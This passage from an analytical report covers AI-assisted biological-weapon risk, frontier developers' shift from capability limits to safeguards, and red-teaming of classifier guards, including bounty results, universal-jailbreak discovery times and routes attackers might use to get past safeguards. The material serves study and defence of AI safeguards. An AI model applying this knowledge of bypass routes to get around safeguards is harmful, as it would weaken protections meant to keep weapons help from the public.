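Nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale, and Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. This record cannot show which estimate is right, because 50 years without such an epidemic would be more likely than not under either one. The chance would be 93% if the annual risk were 0.15%, and 59% if it were 1.05%.

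Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, such as the results of a trial. But the most accurate fifth of the later panel gave a median risk of 0.18%, not very different from the full panel's 0.3%. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle half of the panel ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

The absolute figures therefore deserve little weight in deciding whether to release a model. The comparisons within each exercise are more useful. Both GovAI's reviewers and the institute's experts expected risk to rise several times over once novices could do the laboratory work, and that conclusion does not depend on whether the baseline is 0.1% or 0.3%.

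### Model safeguards and DNA screening

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much protective measures would reduce the risk. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. The median fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase from AI.

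That reduction cannot be credited to model safeguards alone, because the 0.4% also depends on DNA screening and a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. The experts had to assume these measures were in force. Their answer is therefore evidence that working protections would reduce the risk substantially, but it does not show that developers can keep them working.

Righetti's formula helps to separate the effect of model safeguards from that of DNA screening. His figures for the AI scenario assume no new protections. Model safeguards can remove only the risk that the model adds, so perfect ones would reduce the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.05% to the baseline of 0.15%. Screening affects *O*, the chance of overcoming real-world obstacles, which applies to every attacker. If better screening halved *O* for everyone, the risk would fall to about 0.5% without any model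 safeguards, and the baseline would also halve. Safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would reduce the total to 0.24% on their own, or to 0.12% combined with the better screening. In the *q* × *u* calculation, a jailbreak raises *q* but doesn't affect a DNA supplier's checks.

Screening would also still apply to someone using a stolen or open-weight model. However, some suppliers do not screen, and AI might help people get orders past those that do. Righetti includes such help in his scenario but leaves *O* unchanged, because he assumes that the attackers AI newly enables would be less skilled on average, which would roughly cancel the effect of that help. If AI were better at defeating screening than he assumes, the risk would be higher than his estimate, and screening would be a less reliable backup when model safeguards fail.

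## When developers stopped relying on capability limits

Developers had to decide which models to release and how to protect them before better forecasts were available. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman of ailabwatch wrote that, until three months earlier, AI companies had said their best models could not help with a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

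### The record by company

The table shows the last leading model that each company released as lacking dangerous biological capabilities, and the first for which it relied on safeguards.

| Company | Last model released as lacking the capability | First model that relied on safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3 months |
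| OpenAI | o3-pro (June 2025) | ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | 1 month |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview in March 2025, general release in June) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2 to 5 months |
| xAI | – | Grok 4 (July 2025) | – |

xAI has no gap because Stein-Perlman names no earlier model that it had cleared in this way. Grok 4 had been on sale for about a month when xAI announced that it had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards.

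The companies use different names for their thresholds, but the dates refer to roughly the same ability. *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting post on LessWrong, matches OpenAI's "High" level to Anthropic's threshold for substantial help to novices. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus among its member companies on a core biosafety threshold.

The gaps show how little warning the companies had before they could no longer rely on capability limits. Reliable safeguards take months to build, so a developer that started only when its tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in a new model would probably have had to delay the release or go ahead without them. The gaps do not measure how long capability limits lasted. Anthropic first tied its safeguards to capability thresholds in September 2023 and kept every model under its baseline protections for the next 20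 months.

The four dates are not independent measurements, either. Anthropic believes its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and notes that some companies later added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Once one company said it could no longer rule out the danger, its competitors may have found it harder to rule it out for models of similar ability. The true dates could also be earlier, since Stein-Perlman thought the companies had never shown that the previous generation was safe.

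Anthropic still relied on capability limits for smaller models after it had stopped doing so for its strongest ones. In October 2025, five months after Opus 4, it released Claude Haiku 4.5, a major commercial product, under its baseline protections.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 had two relevant levels of protection. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the baseline and included refusal training. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) added classifier guards and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic explained when it released Opus 4 that a model needed ASL-3 protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold.

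Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company came to adopt the Level 3 protections. In February 2025, it judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for requiring them, but noticed some improvement on proxy tasks for weapons work. It then decided to apply them to its next leading model whether or not tests showed a need. Staff wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice running them.

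Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less and stayed at the baseline. None of this proved that Opus 4 could give a novice enough help to make a weapon. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in *Time*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Kaplan said the model was close enough for Anthropic to prefer caution.

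Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the baseline protections if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. Nine months later, testing had not resolved the question, and Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. By then, it had made the precaution a rule, applying the stronger protections to every model with similar or greater general capabilities.

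The rule also changed how Anthropic uses its expensive uplift trials. Anthropic compares models' scores on automated tests to decide which are as capable as Opus 4, and those models get the stronger protections without a trial. It now reserves the trials for models below the frontier, where it needs more evidence to choose between the two levels and may need a trial to justify the lighter one. This seems sensible because the trials are slow, and a weaker model can stay on sale long enough for the results to still matter.

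Anthropic could be cautious more easily because its safeguards were ready. If they had not been, the company would have had to choose between delaying its best model and deciding that the evidence of danger was too weak to justify a delay. Perrigo points out that Anthropic judged its own compliance with its policy and faced no outside penalty for breaking it, except possible damage to its reputation. The company answered that the policy gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards on time, since it could not release new models without them.

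### How much evidence the companies published

All four companies now relied on safeguards, but they published very different amounts of evidence that the safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman compared their disclosures as of August 2025. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their plans and decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to defeat, though neither had made a complete safety case.

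Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but it published almost nothing about them and did not say that they blocked harmful outputs. xAI said it had deployed "filters" but did not explain what they were or how well they worked. It also claimed that, even without the filters, its model answered no harmful requests by default and only 1% with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a known chemical weapon, though he acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

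He was more critical of how the companies protected their weights. RAND grades weight security from SL1 to SL5, and he considered SL3 appropriate for the models of the time because criminals might steal and publish the weights.

| Company | What it said about the security of its weights | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against insiders with access | Adequate if true, but the exception probably covers many people |
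| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | No substantive detail; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Meets SL2 | Believable but inadequate |
| xAI | Protected against motivated attackers who do not work for a state | Very implausible |

Anthropic had added the exception for insiders just before it was due to meet its standard. Stein-Perlman presumed the company could not have met the old version.

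This is one critic's reading of documents from a single month, and the companies may have had better protections than they described. Still, it suggests that when a company gives up capability limits, outsiders have to depend more on what it chooses to publish. They can test for themselves whether a public model seems to know much about biology, but they cannot inspect a company's security or see how often its classifiers fail.

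The companies' commitments also depended on what competitors did. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, and both promised to say so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. A safeguard can therefore end because of another company's decision, even if nobody has found a way past it.

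### Two arguments in one risk report

Anthropic used both kinds of argument in its February 2026 risk report. It kept Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3 and older models at the baseline, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had the stronger protections.

Anthropic wrote that its weaker models add little catastrophic risk because they could not help attackers much, "even if fully accessible to them". It described their safeguards only briefly for the same reason. In a planning exercise where a score of 0.80 would have called for stronger protections, Sonnet 4 scored about 0.64. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on a similar exercise. That 0.04 margin is weak evidence on its own, since the stronger Mythos 5 later also fell below the same threshold.

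The argument for the stronger models is much longer because Anthropic had to consider every way somebody might get around the safeguards. An attacker could use a published universal jailbreak, discover one, or buy one on the black market. They could misuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the weights, or use a copy that somebody else had stolen. They could also try to piece together what they needed by asking harmless-looking questions. Anthropic gave reasons for thinking each of these routes was unlikely to succeed, and withheld one other route from the public version.

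These reasons depend on Anthropic's expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions without making the answers worse. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. Its safeguards are meant to block such requests too, but it had less confidence in them in that scenario.

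The safeguards argument also depended on the guards running. Anthropic wrote that an outage would be worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected outages to be rare. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that all three blocked the same content. Yet when it published the report, the guards had been off for about nine months on the contractor platforms that The Next Web later wrote about.

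Anthropic used both arguments even for a single model, Opus 4.6. For known weapons, it relied on safeguards, although it remained very unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. For novel weapons, it relied on the model's limited capabilities, and the only measure it listed was continued testing. It had not extended its classifier guards to all the research that might contribute to a novel weapon, because blocking so much biology could seriously slow beneficial science. Anthropic was not sure that any way of reducing this risk to a very low level would do society more good than harm.

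Part of this capability limit was deliberate. Anthropic had removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, and it thought a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training.

### One model with two levels of safeguard

By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the announcement of its new model, the company explained that it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work.

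On 9 June Anthropic released the model as Mythos 5 to a small group of approved cybersecurity users and as Fable 5 to the public. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Handoffs across all restricted subjects, including cybersecurity, occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Opus 4.8 was more capable than the models that had needed ASL-3 protections in February, and it had its own classifier guards to block help with known weapons. But it was supposed to lack Fable's ability in advanced research. The arrangement thus used guards against novices and a capability limit against expert teams. It also reduced the drawback that had troubled Anthropic in February, because a scientist whose question Fable would not answer could still get an answer from a strong model.

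This differs from an ordinary inability argument because Anthropic has to show only that its fallback model is unable to help, not that its best model is. If the fallback model becomes too capable, the company can choose an older one, so the limit can last as long as the company is willing to give some users a less capable model.

In practice, Anthropic has moved in the other direction, and by August the fallback was the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology than Mythos 5, but the two scored about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, so any gap probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in longer research tasks. Anthropic would need to remeasure the gap each time it changes the fallback.

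The capability limit also depends on the classifiers that redirect requests. If a dangerous request gets past them, Fable answers it with its full ability. To find attacks spread across many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic from Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days.

Anthropic withdrew both models three days after the launch because of a dispute about cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company argued that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous, because less capable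 models could find the same vulnerabilities. By this reasoning, the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what it lets people do that they could not do with weaker models, so even a developer that relies on safeguards needs to measure capabilities well.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In November, Anthropic invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Each approval removes the fallback for the people it covers, so preventing misuse by them depends more on vetting and the remaining safeguards.

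### Thresholds that tests could not settle

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to introducing specific safeguards if a model crossed specific capability levels. The company also hoped that crossing a level would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

In its February 2026 post on version 3 of the policy, Anthropic admitted that this second hope had largely failed. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so although it could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, it had only a weak case for asking the whole industry to do the same. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it had planned for more capable models. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone, and its roadmap sets public goals instead of hard commitments.

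Anthropic has changed its thresholds as well as its commitments. In 2025 the threshold for novices covered significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its successor, CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic then reworded CB-2 between its February and August risk reports. Anyone working out how long a capability limit lasted therefore has to check whether the threshold changed during that time.

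Uncertain measurement may also bias developers toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post about the Mythos 5 decision, argues that one missing or doubtful step is enough for a developer to conclude that a model has not crossed CB-2, whereas concluding that it has requires evidence that the model could support almost an entire weapons project. Because no company can ethically test the whole project, some step will always be missing or doubtful, and an honest developer could keep concluding "not crossed" for too long.

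Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, and to Fable 5 after concluding that the model was below CB-2. The post accepts this but objects that these protections were at the company's discretion. Anthropic could have left out the extra safeguards on Fable 5 without breaking any rule set in advance.

That objection is stronger for Fable 5 than for Opus 4. The 2025 policy required stronger protections unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so an inconclusive test led to more protection. Under the CB-2 judgement, by contrast, the model is treated as below the threshold until the evidence shows that it can replace scarce experts. This suggests that the problem lies more in what a developer concludes from uncertain tests than in the uncertainty itself.

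The LessWrong post proposes intermediate warning levels based on things a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often people have to correct it. For example, Anthropic could have promised more protection once graders estimated that a team's 16 hours with a model replaced ten days of work. Mythos 5.2 would have passed that level in November, but Opus 5.5 would not. Such a rule would also address Mowshowitz's criticism that these verdicts were "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good.

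A number chosen in advance could still be wrong. Graders' estimates vary with the problem, and a company can revise a warning level as easily as a threshold. But outsiders could see the revision, and the company would have to explain why it no longer considered a result alarming.

### What the law requires

Some of these decisions are no longer purely voluntary. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses companies that have not signed it.

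Companies that sign the Code agree to define acceptable risk in advance and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. Before release, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe the justification has failed. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

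The Code does not specify the size of the margin or which tests to use. GovAI finds that developers' methods, comparison groups and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare their results. Evaluations also cover trusted access programmes, such as the one for Mythos, less consistently than ordinary releases. GovAI's recommendations include testing those programmes separately and linking each capability threshold to a named response, which would leave developers less discretion when a model crosses a threshold.

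American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds and safeguards, and to review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets a capability threshold or a safety margin.

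In 2025, as Perrigo described, a company that broke its own safety policy risked only its reputation. Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. The developer may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

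## Red-teaming safeguards on hosted models

A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that they are hard to get past. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can recruit people to attack the safeguards and record how often they succeed and how long it takes them. The result depends heavily on who the attackers are, what help they have and what the developer counts as success.

### Designing a red-team exercise

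A weak safeguard can withstand a weak attack, so developers look for skilled attackers and give them an incentive to try. Anthropic has used invited specialists, a public challenge and a standing *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Government testers also attack its models.

Testers usually get more help than a real attacker would. Members of the bounty programme have free access to a copy of the model, and software grades their answers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave American and British government testers the safeguards' internal scores so that they could refine their attempts, and kept in daily contact with them at critical times.

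The reward has to be worth a skilled person's time. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the bounty then paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. The company calculated that someone who earned the maximum after 50 hours would make $520 an hour. At the later maximum of $45,000, that would be $900 an hour. Anthropic also has contractors look for jailbreaks on black markets, since a higher price there would give people a reason not to report what they find.

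Anthropic judges whether an attempt has worked by comparing the answer the tester obtained with those of a helpful-only model. A grading program lists the details that the helpful-only answers usually contain and awards points for those in the tester's answer. In several studies, the pass mark was half the helpful-only score. A universal jailbreak has to pass on all or most of a set of prohibited questions. Nobody tests whether the instructions in the answers would work.

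The safety case by Clymer and colleagues would use results like these to estimate how long safeguards delay an attacker. Anthropic made a looser argument in 2025. It thought nobody could yet base an estimate of expected harm on real-world statistics, so it aimed to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to a weapon.

### How classifier guards work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic uses written rules to build classifiers that block harmful requests. The rules list permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, as well as prohibited ones, because otherwise the classifiers would block too many harmless requests.

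A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples for variety, and another automated step adds simulated attacks. Sharma and colleagues train the guards on this synthetic material together with ordinary harmless text. They do not have to wait for examples of real misuse, and when they learn of a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

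The original system had one guard for the user's input and another for the model's output. As the model wrote, the output guard repeatedly estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer once that estimate passed a threshold. The guard had to judge the answer before it was finished because the service could not take back text the user had already read.

A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. In automated tests, an improved version of the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That is 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. If ten of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 3,790 of the extra refusals would be mistakes.

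A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that used less compute and raised fewer false alarms. Further red-teaming had exposed weaknesses in checking inputs and outputs separately, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates each answer in the context of the request. This took about 50% more compute. To reduce that, they added a lighter classifier that checks every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. In the final version, this first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which the service has already computed. When they ran this version on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

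That figure is an average over all users, and most of them never ask about biology. If biology made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the false alarms, the guards would wrongly flag 5% of biology exchanges. Even when the overall rate is low, false alarms can seriously frustrate the scientists who most need the model's help.

### Anthropic's studies of 2025

For their main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten prohibited questions. Usage logs suggested that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% range 3,242 to 7,417), and the usual summary of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the lower end of that range. Nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody obtained more than six with a similar level of detail.

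One participant appeared to succeed because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker would benefit as much from such an error as from a classifier failure, so red teams need to test the whole service.

The prototype refused harmless requests too often for everyday use. The study therefore shows how well safeguards can work when a developer tolerates many false alarms, and a more permissive version might do worse.

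Anthropic then ran a public challenge, with eight questions, to test its safeguards against chemical weapons misuse. It reported that 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they took 50 hours on average. Even after passing seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. The sixth question required at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grading program, and a real attacker would not have that feedback.

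The 50-hour average covers only the people who succeeded, so it understates the total effort per success. If the other 335 people had each spent five hours before giving up, the total, including the 200 hours spent by the four who succeeded, would be 1,875 hours, or about 470 per success. The relevant figure depends on the attacker, since an exceptionally skilled person might need 50 hours and someone of ordinary skill might never succeed.

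The two studies used different people, questions and guards, so their results don't show that the guards became weaker. A public challenge may also attract talented attackers whom its organizers would not have thought to invite.

### How much did the successful bypasses reveal?

Anthropic published average scores for the answers that passed in the public challenge. The last column divides the bypass score by the helpful-only score.

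| Question | Bypass score | Pass mark | Helpful-only score | Bypass as share of helpful-only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 69% |

The successful bypasses scored an average of 4.8 points for the detail that the grader was looking for, about 69% of the helpful-only model's average of 7.0. Anthropic took this as a sign that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

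However, it also pointed out that participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. On six of the eight questions, the average bypass score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The pass marks averaged 63% of the helpful-only scores. The table excludes failed answers, so no average could have fallen below its pass mark. The 69% therefore reflects where Anthropic set the pass marks more than how much a determined person could have extracted. On the second question, the bypasses scored higher than the helpful-only model.

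Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the loss on a separate test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score dropped to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. This is better evidence that some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and it shows how much the damage varies. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage. More recent research described by the AI Security Leaderboard suggests that the loss disappears in more capable models.

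### From the tested guards to the deployed ones

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave several reasons for caution about the results of the two studies. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the tested ones and had a lower target for false alarms, both of which could make them weaker. An attacker's real questions might be easier to get answered than the ones in the test. Red-teamers were also new to this kind of safeguard and would probably improve with practice, as would the model's defenders.

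Anthropic partly addressed the first concern with automated tests. It ran successful bypasses from the earlier bounty against both systems. The guards that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the smaller guards it was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. The smaller guards also blocked 99.7% of another 10,000 attempts that used known methods. These results make it unlikely that the smaller guards were much worse against old attacks, but they don't measure resistance to new ones.

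Anthropic relied on finding and fixing new attacks quickly. To test this approach, it divided about 16,000 prompts from the first study by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier ones, and trained a guard on the results. The new guard cut the success rate of the later prompts from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. It took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, although deployment could take days. The test was fairly easy, since the later prompts came from the same study as the earlier ones and probably had much in common with them.

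Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. This share depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If one appeared every 50 days and Anthropic took five days to fix it, attackers could use one on 10% of days. If each fix took 25 days, the share would be 50%.

By February 2026, nine months after these safeguards launched, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for them, which was better than it had predicted. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its bounty program and outside testers had found privately, and it was still working on the latest one. Its record so far had depended more on jailbreaks staying private than on fast fixes. Anthropic also acknowledged that its contractors might not have gained access to the private spaces where people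 share jailbreaks.

### Later guards and tougher testers

Cunningham and colleagues used a bounty programme to compare three versions of the safeguards. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions. Because some versions received more attacks than others, they divided the number of high-risk bypasses by the number of queries.

| Guard | Queries | High-risk bypasses | Per million queries |
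|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single guard for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first guard, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the single guard had been no better than the original pair, testers would have found about four high-risk bypasses on average in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer about 21% of the time. The result for the two-stage system is more convincing, because the same calculation gives about 5%. Both calculations treat the discoveries as independent and the original rate as exact. The two-stage test also used different questions and payments.

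The discovery times are also mixed. Testers reported taking 27 hours on average to find the four bypasses of the original pair that worked on all eight questions. Only one bypass of the single guard worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. High-risk bypasses of the two-stage system took 33 hours on average to find, but none obtained answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

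However, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had measured only what its own participants could do, so a developer relying on its results alone might have wrongly concluded that the guards would stop everyone. Cunningham and colleagues then tested the final version for more than 1,700 hours, and no one found a universal jailbreak. That version did better than all the others on their measures, but the jailbreaks experts found in its predecessor are a reason not to treat the result as proof that none exist.

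Automation may also make hours of human effort a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led thezvi to conclude that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. Anthropic aims for its internal red team to find more jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Until the team can do that, the company's evidence depends heavily on a few outside experts, who do not always get to test a model before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 in advance, though it said it was working to expand access.

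### How much expert time a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak of the first model for questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

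The 40-fold increase may not hold for other models or subjects, because it comes from one pair of models and the institute chose a subject that companies defend especially well. The expert also used an already public weakness against the first model, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it, while the second model required a new jailbreak. But published methods save attackers time too, and blocking those methods is part of what a good safeguard does.

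Protection remains very uneven. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute took five hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes to bypass those against other harmful content. Simple, widely available methods still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, as capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment, and the institute also found that a model's protection depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into it.

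In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the 2025 result for biology, but the two figures cover different subjects, so they do not show a trend.

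### Why every system can fail while safeguards improve

By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. This is consistent with the rise in the effort needed to find one, because its experts could keep working until they succeeded. With enough skilled work, every system may eventually fail, but the time it takes can still grow from minutes to hours or weeks.

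In a simple model, an attacker has the same chance of finding a bypass in every hour of work and takes an average of *m* hours to find one. The chance of success within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). The numbers below are illustrative, and 70 hours represents someone who takes ten times as long as an expert who needs seven.

| Average time to find a bypass | One person tries for 5 hours | A team tries for 100 hours | 1,000 people try for 5 hours each |
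|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 7 hours | 51% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 70 hours | 7% | 76% | nearly 100% |

A stronger safeguard greatly hinders one impatient person but barely hinders a large crowd, so developers need to know whether successful attackers publish their methods. If they do, even novices can use what experts have found. If they instead report their methods for a reward, the developer can fix the safeguard before many others find the same weakness. The difference between finding a method and publishing it also explains how the institute could break every system while Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for its own safeguards.

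Real attackers differ in skill, and some would never succeed, so the chance of success is not constant. The statistical model also leaves out patches to the safeguards, which force attackers to start again, and account bans. Anyone who reaches an AI model through a route without safeguards, such as the contractor platforms The Next Web described, avoids this work entirely.

The institute argues that delay is valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails. Strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others prepare for a dangerous ability before cheaper, less protected models make it widely available. The length of this period depends on the least protected model that has the ability, so one developer cannot extend it indefinitely by improving its own safeguards.

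### The dispute over universal jailbreaks

Most of these exercises count a safeguard as defeated only when one method works on many questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that only such a method, called a universal jailbreak, would give a novice the help needed to make a weapon. They reason that making a weapon involves many steps, so the model would have to help with most of them. Its answers would also have to be detailed and reliably correct, because a novice could not check them.

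In 2025, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need help for weeks or months, and it provisionally left other threats out of its main analysis. Safeguards that frequently interrupt such a long project could protect well even if they sometimes fail.

thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but thinks a single exchange could also provide substantial uplift. A project may be stuck on only one obstacle, or on a few, and one good answer could remove it. If so, an attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and a measure that ignores narrower ones will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

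The result of the public challenge depends heavily on this assumption. Four people defeated the guards if success requires eight answers, but 339 did if one answer is enough. Some of those 339 answers would not have removed a real obstacle, and the first question may have been an easy one. But a developer that reported only the smaller number would not reveal how often the guards let a single answer through.

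Anthropic replied in its February 2026 report that people with months available are far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from one conversation. It said it would have less confidence in its protections if that were wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic added in August that models have poor strategic judgement, so a single interaction is unlikely to help anyone much. He objects that an attacker may already have a strategy and lack only a specific piece of knowledge.

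Anthropic's assumption seems reasonable for complete novices, since participants in the Active Site trial struggled at many stages. Still, about half of those who attempted one task made a wrong choice that one good answer could have prevented. That answer would have removed one obstacle, but they would still have had to do the practical work.

The objection is much stronger for people with training. They can recognise a correct answer, may already have solved most of their problems, and are more likely to know exactly what they are missing. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes people with a basic scientific education, so the objection matters even for known weapons. Testing only for universal jailbreaks would be a poor measure of protection against expert teams.

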